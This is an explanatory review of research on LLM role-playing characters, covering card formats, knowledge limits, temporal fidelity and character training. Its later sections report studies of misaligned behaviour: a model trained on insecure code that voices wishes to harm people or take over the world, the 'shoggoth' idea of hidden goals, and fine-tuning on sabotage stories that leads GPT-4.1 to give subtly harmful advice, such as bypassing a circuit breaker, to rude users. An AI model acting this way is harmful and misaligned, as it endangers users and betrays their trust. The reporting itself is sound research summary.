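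Retrieval survived ChatHaruhi, but richer collections replaced its bank of script extracts. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move from imitating style towards modelling personality, consistent behaviour and long-term memory. (The main alternative to all this prompting is to fine-tune the model on the character.)

### Whether the format of the card matters

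Makers put a lot of effort into arranging their cards, and *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* suggests that much of it is wasted. Wang and colleagues wrote up characters from ten English and six Chinese novels in three ways:

1. a plain narrative summary
2. a card with fields for personality, relationships and so on
3. a structured profile with labelled scenes, plus instructions for choosing the relevant scene, staying within the character's knowledge and replying naturally

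They tried all three on seven small open models, with one reply per test. On a ten-point scale, switching from the summary to the card changed a model's average by −0.04 to +0.09, while switching to the structured profile raised it by 0.17 to 0.50. When they tested the profile's two parts separately on two of the models, the labelled scenes helped more than the instructions.

Larger models hardly benefited from the structured profile. Qwen3-Max scored 8.08 with the summary and 8.07 with the profile, while GLM-4.7 scored 8.11 and 8.13. The scores come from one run with a model judge, adjusted to match one human rater, so differences this small mean little. A maker using a strong model can probably describe the character in ordinary prose and spend the time saved checking that description against the book.

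### Motives and actions

Motives are harder to supply than traits, because they change from scene to scene. The main CoSER test shows that they matter. A model receives the setting of a scene, the characters' profiles and what each character wants, and then plays every part for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o compares the result with the original scene and lists the flaws, rating each from 1 to 5 for severity. The score for each of four qualities is

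100 − 5 × (total severity of the flaws) + 1.5 × (length of the conversation),

where the last term makes up for the fact that longer conversations contain more flaws. On 200 scenes, GPT-4o's own performance averaged 59.95. It fell to 56.34 without the motives and to 56.89 when the model couldn't write out the characters' thoughts.

But those motives came from the scenes the models had to recreate. No such note exists for a conversation about weeding between Tom and a stranger. The memory-driven study similarly objects that detailed scene descriptions inflate scores and leave models unprepared for real conversations.

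A character's actions can reveal more than its speech. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier dataset, LifeChoices, which tests models on 1,462 decisions from 388 novels. *ACTOR* adds smaller, everyday behaviour. Gao and colleagues used models to extract characters' behaviour from 143 literary works, recording what each character thought, what they said or did, and what happened as a result. They counted deliberate silence as an action.

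Some of these records became 17,560 multiple-choice questions. For each, a model is given a short profile, some earlier behaviour and the current scene, with the names removed. It then picks the character's next action from four options. One is from the book, and the other three were generated by a model to be plausible but out of character. Random guessing would score 25%. Qwen-3-32B scored highest among models without ACTOR training, at 78.3%. That training raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 77.0% to 86.0%, and it did almost as well on books it hadn't trained on (85.7%).

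Gao and colleagues also tested their three trained models with parts of the prompt removed. All three did worse without the profile or the recent scenes. Removing the record of earlier turning points changed the two Qwen models' accuracy by at most half a point and slightly improved the third model's, possibly because the profile already contained the same information.

The questions may be easier than they look. One published sample is recognisably from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, with the names removed. A baronet's young heir meets the baronet's eldest daughter in London, and the options are that he behaves agreeably, treats her with open disdain, defers slavishly to her father or presses her hand "with ardent presumption". The first is correct, but it is also the only one that doesn't sound like a caricature, so a model might choose it without any information about him. One sample can't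 show how common this is. Gao and colleagues removed one part of the prompt at a time, so their results don't show how well a model would do from the options alone.

Another sample has the opposite problem. The profile of a chambermaid gives only her job, and the model must choose between replies that include "Certainly not" and "Never, sir". Only the first is in the book, but it's hard to see why the second would be out of character. The author had to pick one reply, and no other counts as faithful.

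### What makers do on Character.AI

Most people who make characters fill in a form instead of using a pipeline like this. Kieserman and colleagues reproduce the form on Character.AI, which has a 500-character description and an optional "definition" of up to 32,000 characters, more than 5,000 words. The definition holds instructions for how the character behaves and responds, and the form prompts the maker with "What's your Character's backstory? How do you want it to talk or act?"

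Kieserman and colleagues tested how the platform used these fields. They made 40 copies of a character and gave its age as 21 in a different field for each group of ten. When asked how old they were, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused. They then made 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and as the number of conflicting ages grew, the chatbot became more likely to give an age that wasn't in any of them. A long card could easily contain contradictions like these, so a maker should state each fact only once.

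Many makers aren't trying to reproduce a source text. Only 39% of the most popular descriptions in the study included a character from an existing work, compared with 57% in a random sample, and 63% of the popular ones set up an intimate relationship with the user. When makers do borrow a character, they often put it in a new situation. One description places Ghost, a soldier from the *Call of Duty* games, in a task force that has decided to torture the user. For a wholly invented character, the description is the only source text, so nothing can be lost in extraction, but whatever the maker leaves out is undetermined.

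The Reddit posts give more personal reasons for using the platform. Some people wanted help with writer's block or with fan fiction they had never finished. One rehearsed situations that had triggered mental health episodes. Another loved Victorian history but couldn't find a good character to role-play with.

Makers also complained that they couldn't tell how the form affected the chatbot, and worked it out by trial and error. Some characters derailed the role-play even after their makers had written them at length and with care. One user wanted a character who would fall in love slowly, but the character proposed marriage after a single compliment. When things went wrong, some users blamed the company, others the maker or whoever was chatting. A few makers warned in the character's greeting that they didn't fully control what it might say.

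## Keeping a character to what it knows at a given point in its story

A character card can list what Inspector Lestrade knows, but the facts he doesn't know are too many to list. Early in *A Study in Scarlet*, Holmes looks out of the window at Baker Street, sees a messenger and tells Watson that the man is a retired sergeant of Marines. The messenger comes upstairs and confirms it. If a user asks a Lestrade chatbot what the messenger used to do, "He was a sergeant of Marines" is correct according to the book, but it is unfaithful to the character because Lestrade wasn't there and never heard the deduction.

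The usual ways of improving a chatbot make this mistake more likely. A maker who puts the whole novel in the prompt, or lets retrieval search all of it, gives Lestrade Watson's memories. A model that learned the novel in training may have them already. To meet premise 2, a maker has to give the model what Lestrade knows and keep it from using what he doesn't. The maker also has to convey how a character changes, since more than the character's knowledge may be different by the end of a novel.

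### Questions set at one moment

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "point-in-time role-playing" and a test for it. Earlier tests used questions such as whether Beethoven could write Python code, which a model can decline with little knowledge of Beethoven. A Harry Potter dataset from 2023 placed characters at particular moments, but none of its 149 test items was about the future and only one was about an event the character had missed.

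Ahn and colleagues took 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. They set each one at particular moments, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year at school, and used GPT-4 to help produce 10,895 questions drawn from the characters' own stories. A model judge graded the answers with a note in front of it of what the character should know. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o did well only when the character had been present:

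| Question about | Example | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|
| The future | "Who is your wife?" to Harry in his first year | 46% |
| A past event the character missed | Whether Hermione saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak | 74% |
| A past event the character saw | The same question to Ron, who was there | 90% |
| Other past facts, some with a false premise | How Harry "became Slytherin" (he didn't) | 65.5% |

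The prompt had given the model the date and told it not to mention anything later.

Retrieval made GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, worse at questions about a character's future. Its score fell from 46.5% without retrieval to 33.5% when the software could search the whole series. Stopping the search at the character's current moment raised the score to only 50%, presumably because the model still remembered the rest of the books from training.

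Adding a separate check before the character replies did work. The same model first works out which book and chapter the question refers to. If that point is in the character's future, the software adds a warning not to answer. If it is in the past, the model checks whether the character was there, and the software adds a warning if not. With these warnings and the restricted search, GPT-4o scored 95.5% on questions about future events. Its score on events the character had seen fell from 90% to 86%, because the check was sometimes wrong. With the same help, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored only 62% on questions about future events. The method also requires the model to place an event in the story, which would be difficult for an unpublished novel.

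The judge also scored personality, and the warnings lowered GPT-4o's score by about 0.2 points out of 7. Ahn and colleagues found that characters who admitted ignorance showed less of their personality, and that the judge seemed to score characters higher when they revealed everything. A maker who chooses prompts by a general "in character" score could therefore end up with a character who talks about events from later in its story.

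### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might be better at noticing what a character can't know. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether noticing is the difficulty. They used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions and asked about things outside each character's time or world. They asked whether the character had heard of the thing and, in a separate run, asked for a fact about it, offering four answers and the option to decline.

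| Model | Recognises the limit | Declines the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

GPT-5.5 usually said that the character had never heard of someone, but more often than not it then answered a question about that person. To rule out lucky guesses, Han and colleagues looked at questions about people from outside the character's world. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 had recognised the limit of the character's knowledge and still picked the true answer. When it played the person in question and was asked for the same facts, it got 510 right.

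A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct fact, which may make mistakes more likely than in ordinary conversation. The newer models also improve greatly on GPT-4o. But the result changes which premise some mistakes count against. If a model playing Holmes describes the Reichenbach Falls ten years early, even though it can state that Holmes doesn't know about them yet, it has the information and isn't acting on it. Premise 3 then fails rather than premise 2, although the mistake looks like a failure to tell the model what Holmes doesn't know.

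Characters also reveal facts they shouldn't know when those facts are in the prompt. Games often give a model the full state of a scene, including things its character can't perceive. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of two mechanics discussing where someone has hidden a mirror. They speak Spanish, which a character within earshot doesn't understand. Yet if a companion wants to know what the men were talking about, the character brings up a mirror and the warehouse where it is hidden.

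To separate leaks from guesses, Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that hid a different object in a different place. The measure is

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own secret − share naming the twin's secret.

A character who guesses will name each about equally often, so guesses cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. When asked directly, most of these models correctly stated what the character could perceive. One reply said the character couldn't understand the speech, then revealed its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." The secrets also affected actions. When four of the models chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact moved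 their choices towards the right place by 49 to 63 points.

Most of the leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages its character spoke, but 3 when Zhang set it to reason for longer. How well a model did could also depend on incidental details of the prompt. Rearranging the scene information raised one open model, Gemma-4-31B, from 0 to 62 points, and a combination of format changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. A developer who finds that a character keeps its secrets in one prompt format therefore can't assume it will keep them in another.

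Zhang also found a simple remedy, giving the model only what the character observes. The character can still report that two mechanics were speaking Spanish, but the model never receives their words. This is easy for a single scene, but a novel has thousands of facts, and someone has to decide which characters could know each one.

### A memory for each character

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits characters to what they know at a given point in the story, using eight novels that include *A Study in Scarlet*, *Dracula* and *Tom Sawyer*. Its system, ReverieMem, came out in June 2026. Like other pipelines, it first uses a model to cut the book into scenes and extract information, but it then builds a separate memory for each main character.

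The memory has three parts. One is a set of scene memories, written in the first person by a model that can't see later chapters. Watson's memory of meeting Holmes includes his surprise that Holmes knew he had been in Afghanistan. Another is a store of short facts, each tagged with the characters who could know it. A character can acquire a fact in four ways:

| How the character knows | Example |
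|---|---|
| Taking part | Stangerson knows that Drebber went to Euston Station because he went with him |
| Watching | Jefferson Hope knows it because he followed them |
| Belonging to a group | Members of the Reform Club know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there |
| Common knowledge | Tom Sawyer and his friends know that summer evenings are long |

The last part holds behaviour patterns, each pairing a description of how the character acts in a situation with lines from the book. Tang and colleagues did not want Holmes to be coldly analytical all the time. His fifty patterns range from the joy of "I've found it!" in the laboratory to the flat "You may do what you like, Doctor" near the end.

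When a user asks something, the system goes through these steps:

1. It finds the character's scene memories that best match the question.
2. The model writes a more specific question about whatever detail is missing, and the software searches only the facts that this character could know. This repeats until the model has enough or reaches a limit.
3. If something emotional has just happened, the model picks a suitable behaviour pattern. Otherwise it keeps the previous one.
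4. The model writes the reply from this material. If the material doesn't support an answer, its instructions are to admit that in the character's own voice.

All this made replies slower, at about 6.4 seconds each compared with 3.0 for a plain character profile.

To test it, Tang and colleagues wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers and an option to decline. The character could know the answer to 2,442 and should decline the other 1,944. Two of the questions are for Dr Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*. He should be able to say where his escaped patient went, because he found the patient there. He should decline to say whom Lucy decided to imitate, because she wrote that in her private diary. Later in the novel the characters pool their journals, so the right response to such a question could change between chapters.

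Recall is the share of answerable questions the system gets right, and refusal is the share of the others it declines. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean:

combined score = 4386 ÷ (2442 ÷ recall + 1944 ÷ refusal).

Plain retrieval from the whole book had 63.8% recall but only 10.0% refusal, which gives

4386 ÷ (2442 ÷ 0.638 + 1944 ÷ 0.100) = 4386 ÷ (3828 + 19,440) ≈ 0.189, or 18.9%.

ReverieMem had 68.1% recall and 81.2% refusal:

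4386 ÷ (2442 ÷ 0.681 + 1944 ÷ 0.812) = 4386 ÷ (3586 + 2394) ≈ 0.733, or 73.3%.

This formula gives a low score to a system that does well on one kind of question at the expense of the other. By a simple count, plain retrieval got about 40% of all the questions right. A chatbot that declined every question would get 44%, but its combined score would be zero.

Every system in the test ran on the same model, GPT-5 mini. Tang and colleagues also removed or altered parts of ReverieMem to see what each contributed:

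| System | Recall | Refusal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld, an earlier system for characters from novels | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without scene memories | 79.6% | 47.0% | 60.9% |
| ReverieMem without the fact store | 10.8% | 93.1% | 17.8% |
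| ReverieMem with every fact open to every character | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem with the tags shuffled | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

The scene memories seem to make the system decline more often. Without them, it answered more questions correctly but also answered many it should have declined. Without the fact store, it declined nearly everything. Giving every character access to every fact cut the refusal rate by 31 points, so the tags matter a great deal. Even then, the system declined about half the questions it should have, five times as often as plain retrieval did. The scene memories and the instruction to admit ignorance probably account for much of the remaining refusal.

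These results should be discounted somewhat, because the same people built the system and the test. Their tags determine both which facts ReverieMem can retrieve and which questions a character should decline. If a tag wrongly marks a fact as known to Lestrade, ReverieMem can use it and be marked correct, while a rival that rightly declines to answer is marked wrong. Tang and colleagues checked each question against its scene and removed borderline cases, but no outside readers repeated the check. An independent answer key would probably narrow the 34.6-point lead over BookWorld but is unlikely to eliminate it, since the tags would have to be wrong very often to explain plain retrieval's 10%.

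The evidence for the behaviour patterns is weaker. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare stories written with and without the patterns, using 60 pairs that followed a script and 60 that didn't. It chose the version with the patterns as better written 93% of the time in both sets. It chose that version as more faithful to the character 58% of the time with a script and 50% without one. Separate personality ratings fell from 4.93 to 3.30 out of 5 without the patterns. But they fell slightly further without the scene memories (3.15) or the fact store (3.23), so the drop isn't specific to the patterns.

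Filtering also can't remove what a model learned in training. Six of the eight novels are public-domain classics that were very likely in GPT-5 mini's training data, and even the full system answered nearly a fifth of the questions it should have declined. The method should work best for a character from an unpublished book, because the model won't have been trained on it.

### Characters who change

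Phase fidelity means matching a character as it is at a given stage of its story. A list of permitted facts isn't enough to achieve this, because a character's temperament can change as well as its knowledge. A chatbot playing the young Harry Potter might never mention his future wife, yet still forgive an enemy with a patience he only learns years later.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARCANE*, published a test of it in June 2026. They describe each change in a character as an arc between two poles. One of Harry's arcs runs from "Punitive Justice" in the first book to "Empathic Forgiveness" in the fifth. A model makes the arcs as follows:

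1. It goes through the novel chapter by chapter in two separate passes, one recording events that affect the character and the other recording the character's state of mind.
2. From each record, it proposes ways in which the character changes, either inwardly or towards another person.
3. It merges the two sets of proposals and discards any that seem to be accidents of the method.
4. It divides each arc into phases, giving the chapters, the character's outlook and the key events for each.

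Models playing three kinds of literary critic then assessed the arcs. For the five books in the main test, human readers made the final decision and kept 205 of the 223 arcs.

The test questions, which Song and colleagues call probes, put the same situation to the character at every phase. In one, a former bully gets in touch ten years later and asks for help. Harry should refuse at an early phase, hesitate in the middle and agree at a late one. For each phase, a model writes a reference answer that gives what the character does and thinks. Another model, which isn't told the intended phase, guesses which phase the answer fits best. If the guess is two or more phases off, the answer is rewritten or dropped. Some probes use scenes from the book, some invent a new situation in the same world, and others move the character to a different era. The full collection has 4,854 probes for 87 characters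 from 19 books.

Song and colleagues compared six kinds of context, all limited to the story so far. A model judge scored the replies against the reference answers out of 100, for actions, reasoning and whether they changed in the right direction from phase to phase. The scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, were typical:

| Context | Score |
|---|---|
| Character's name and current chapter only | 52.4 |
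| Adding summaries of the last five chapters | 57.2 |
| Adding six retrieved passages | 56.7 |
| Adding chapter summaries and passages retrieved to match them | 57.7 |
| Adding hints about time and presence, as in TimeChara | 52.1 |
| Adding the character's arc so far | 62.4 |

The hints that worked well against spoilers had no effect here, because they help a model avoid revealing the future but contain no information about how the character feels now.

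The arc gave the best overall score for all six models, beating the next best context by 2.2 to 8.4 points. The two largest gains came from models that Song and colleagues had trained on their own data, and the other four gained at most 4.7 points. The gain also depended on how far the situation was from the book. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the arc added 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, 5.2 on new situations in the same world and 7.7 on situations outside it. A search can find the relevant passage when the scene is in the book, but it has no passage to find for a situation the book doesn't cover, such as Harry replying to a bully ten years later.

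A maker may not need the whole arc. Song and colleagues cut it to the name of each change and a label for the current phase, about a fortieth of the original length. With this version, two general-purpose models scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full arc. A line or two on a character card might therefore provide most of the benefit. The content does have to be right, because two of the three models tested did no better with another character's arc from the same novel than with no arc.

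Training helped more than any change of context. Song and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to imitate sample answers, which raised its score with the arc from 50.0 to 57.3. They then trained it to prefer the answer for the right phase over one from a neighbouring phase, which raised the score to 60.2. After the first round, the model's Don Quixote still announced his knightly service at every stage, but after the second he dropped the pose once he had repented and turned to his family. A final round rewarded the model for matching the reference answers and raised the score to 68.2. However, that reward covered one phase at a time, and two of three judges, including the one that had supplied the reward, rated the final model worse at changing across the whole story.

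### Whether a model can write the answer key

All of these scores measure agreement with answers that a model wrote. The novel's text constrains the reference answer for a scene taken from it, but for Harry and the bully the model extrapolated the answer from the arc, which the best-scoring chatbot also had in its prompt. The gain is therefore largest where the book provides the least evidence and the prompt most resembles the reference answer. A phase label such as "Punitive Justice" comes close to stating what the judge will look for.

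Song and colleagues acknowledge that an arc is one of several defensible accounts of a character, and they ran a blind check with three readers who knew *Harry Potter*. Without seeing the arc, the readers judged 15 reference answers for Ron Weasley. By majority vote they found all 15 defensible, including the 12 that didn't come directly from a source passage. They also compared 15 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with the arc and one without. They reached a majority on 11 pairs and preferred the arc version in 7 of them. These included all five decided cases set outside the book, which suggests that the gain there doesn't come only from matching the answer key. But they preferred the arc version in only two of the other six, and the study was very small and covered one character.

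Even when the reference answer is defensible, other answers can be faithful too. An eleven-year-old Harry might refuse to help the bully, or he might help but make clear that he hadn't forgiven him. The judge gives partial credit to a reply that reaches the same behaviour by another route, but one that reaches different behaviour will lose marks even if most readers would accept it. A model-written reference is therefore a reasonably good example of a faithful reply, but it doesn't work as the definition of one.

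## Training a character into the model itself

Song and colleagues gained more from training their model than from any change to its prompt. Another advantage of training is that the weights stay the same whatever the user types, while a character card can lose its influence in a long conversation. But a maker can read a card and correct a line of it, and can only find out what training taught a model by testing it, because nobody can read a character from billions of weights.

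In its basic form, fine-tuning takes an example text and adjusts the weights so that each token of it becomes more probable. The quantity it reduces is

loss = − sum of log P(next token | text so far).

The maker chooses the training examples. Researchers have tried scenes from a character's life, replies that follow a written description, and documents about how the character behaves.

### Scenes from a character's life

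An early attempt came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*. They thought a few instructions were too thin to describe a person, and wanted a model to learn a character from experiences, roughly as people acquire their own. They trained nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, in these steps:

1. They took the character's Wikipedia page as a profile.
2. GPT-3.5 read a passage about one period of the character's life and listed scenes that probably happened then.
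3. GPT-3.5 expanded each scene into a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts.
4. It also wrote a few "protective" scenes, fewer than 100 per character, in which someone pesters the character about things they couldn't know and the character is baffled.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on each character's scenes.

The average character had about 1,600 scenes and 750,000 words. Training took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

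The protective scenes worked well in the published example. When an interviewer asked Beethoven how to write a sorting program in Python, the version trained without these scenes answered the question, while the version trained with them asked what the phrase meant. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a description, said it had never heard of Python but went on to talk about sorting algorithms.

GPT-3.5 then graded interviews with the characters. The trained models beat two prompted models of the same size and roughly matched ChatGPT, which was much larger. The trained models expressed their characters' values poorly, possibly because their answers were short. GPT-3.5 had also written the training scenes, which may have biased its grades.

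Another published answer shows a problem with the method. Asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven says his mother was a great help in his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. In fact, she died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues present this answer as closer to how a real person would reply, and it does have more feeling than the others. But a model made up most of the 750,000 words of training text, so errors like this are to be expected, and a maker can't simply delete them from the weights.

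### Replies that follow a constitution

AI companies use what they call character training to shape their default assistants, but they publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* and gave three small open models each of eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious. These personas are temperaments for an assistant rather than particular people.

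Each persona starts from a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One line of the humorous constitution begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Training then has two stages. In the first, called distillation:

1. A larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions.
2. The small model answers the same prompts without it.
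3. Training adjusts the small model's weights to favour the larger model's answers over its own.

The third step uses a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair of answers, it tries to increase

margin = log(new P(in-character answer) ÷ old P(in-character answer)) − log(new P(ordinary answer) ÷ old P(ordinary answer)),

where "old" means before training. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the two answers as well as from the good one.

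In the second stage, called introspection, the partly trained model produces its own training text. It writes 10,000 pieces about itself in response to ten requests, one of which asks for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all of this to fill in details that ten statements can't cover. A Llama model with the nonchalant persona, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Made-up details like this suit an invented assistant, but in a model of Holmes the same process would add facts that aren't in the stories, such as details about his mother.

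The researchers tested how firmly the personas held by adding instructions to 500 prompts that told the model to drop any role-play and respond as its real self. A classifier, a small program trained for the purpose, then predicted which of the eleven personas had produced each reply. The researchers compared character training with a system prompt and with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, pushing its replies towards a trait. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to the default assistant's voice. Steering preserved the personas much better on Llama and Gemma but worked poorly on Qwen. The character-trained models kept their personas best on average.

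Another test started each conversation with an ordinary reply from the original model, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more." This is a fair imitation of a chatbot that has slipped once and needs to recover. The classifier's scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

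An LLM judge also rated the trained models' replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. In one example, steering for sarcasm produced a rant in capital letters. The trained models' replies beat prompted ones on coherence about 90% of the time on Llama and Qwen, but only 57% on Gemma.

These results are good evidence that training makes a temperament harder to dislodge, but weaker evidence about fidelity. The classifier only had to distinguish eleven broad styles, such as sarcasm and poetry, which is much easier than distinguishing Holmes from another vain detective. The coherence judge had also supplied the in-character answers used in training. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and would like human raters to check the results. All three models were small, and larger ones may follow a system prompt more reliably.

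The results can also depend on the starting model. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four newer models, with 9 to 31 billion weights, to be cautious with money. The intended character would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. All four models played this character well when the constitution was in the prompt. After training without it, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

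Statements of identity in the constitution ("I am risk-averse") also worked better than procedures for certain situations, and adding worked examples usually made things worse. However, the best trained Qwen models beat their prompted versions when the researchers changed the form of the decision, for instance by burying it in a longer task. A trained character may therefore generalise better than a prompted one, even if it is weaker on familiar questions.

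### Documents about the character

A model can also learn a character from descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

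Developers now do this on a larger scale with synthetic document fine-tuning. One model writes many documents that treat some disposition as a fact, and another model trained on them behaves as if it were true. For a character from a novel, the equivalent would be to train on reference books and criticism instead of dialogue. The method suits traits that a character rarely puts into words, such as Tom Sawyer's habit of never asking for help. The writer of the documents is also responsible for interpreting the character, because the model learns whatever the writer claims about Tom.

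### What the persona selection model claims

It isn't obvious why statements about Pangolin should change how a model replies. The persona selection model offers an explanation. On this view, a model treats later training as evidence about which of its many characters the assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this with Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs. In this case the rule is

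P(persona | reply) ∝ P(reply | persona) × P(persona),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training on a reply raises the probability of every persona that would have been likely to give it.

The main example is a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained only code. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. A helpful assistant writes insecure code one time in a thousand, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one insecure example, the malicious assistant has a weight of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and the helpful one 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, so the probability of malice rises to about 83%.

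The same reasoning suggests a remedy: changing the training prompts so that the user asks for insecure code. A helpful programmer would also write it on request, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. When researchers made this change, the model learned to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious.

Marks and colleagues also cite models' behaviour as evidence. Claude explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. Human characters in the training text would explain both. Researchers also found evidence inside the model trained on insecure code, where a pattern of activations strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

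A weakness of the theory is that it can explain opposite results after the fact. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless people, so the model had selected a careless persona. Either result fits the formula, depending on how common careless and malicious programmers are in the training text, which nobody has measured. Correct predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

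Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. At one end of the range of views they describe, the model resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, with alien goals that it hides behind the assistant. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for switching between personas. This mechanism could keep users engaged by always switching to the most engaging persona, even if no persona had that goal.

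One of their experiments doesn't fit neatly with the operating system view. In a message, a user says that the assistant will solve a probability problem if a coin lands heads and plan a mass poisoning if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained model it came from had no such bias. The assistant's preferences had affected the text of the user's message. This could mean that the model itself has acquired the preferences, or only that the assistant's traits also affect other text the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which. The question matters for persona chatbots because, if something other than the persona influences the replies, even a perfect description of Holmes wouldn't fully determine what the chatbot does.

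### Traits absorbed from stories

*Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, tested whether fiction about humans can change the assistant. It used stories of 500 to 1,000 words in which one person asks another for advice. In some, the person asking starts to insult the helper, who stays friendly but begins giving subtly harmful advice. In the rest, nobody is rude and the advice is good.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such stories, each presented as the assistant's response to a simple request for a story. They made three versions of the collection, with 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories. Another model then played a user seeking advice on subjects that weren't in the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. In half the conversations, the user insulted the assistant partway through.

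With only 100 sabotage stories, 1.7% of the total, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. Harmful advice became more common as the number of sabotage stories increased. One model trained on sabotage stories recommended bypassing the circuit breaker. With a rude user, the rate was 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.9% after training on the harmless stories alone, so neither rudeness nor story-writing in general can explain the result.

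A second experiment used traits that the characters never expressed in words. Helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted at how they felt. One helper's fingers stop "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". The researchers removed stories that stated a preference outright, and trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind. They then asked it to choose between tasks:

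| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper shows no attitude | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The second column covers tasks that were in none of the stories. The liking for spreadsheets carried over strongly to logic puzzles, but the dislike barely carried over, since 32% is close to the 36% for stories with no attitude.

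The researchers then asked which characters influence the assistant most. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories. In half of them, a helpful character who hears the word "don't" starts talking about bees. In the other half, a dismissive character responds to the same word by talking about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant copied the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smaller, about 30% to 20%, when a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character.

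This pattern, the affinity effect, isn't limited to the default assistant. When a system prompt made the same trained model dismissive, the model copied the dismissive character's quirk more often. It had learned both quirks and associated each with a kind of person.

The researchers also wrote stories that differed only in the university named on objects such as mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant copied the quirks of helpers from universities like Yale and Cambridge 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones. Developers don't train assistants to believe they attended prestigious universities, but the assistant may resemble people who did because it is an expert on many subjects.

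The default assistant is polite, patient and keen to help, which makes it more like Watson than Holmes. Because of the affinity effect, a model trained on the Holmes stories might therefore pick up Watson's habits unless its maker also tells it to be Holmes. This is a guess, since the study used thousands of short, repetitive stories unlike novels, and in one experiment the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed in ordinary text.

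### Whether the stories contradict the persona selection model

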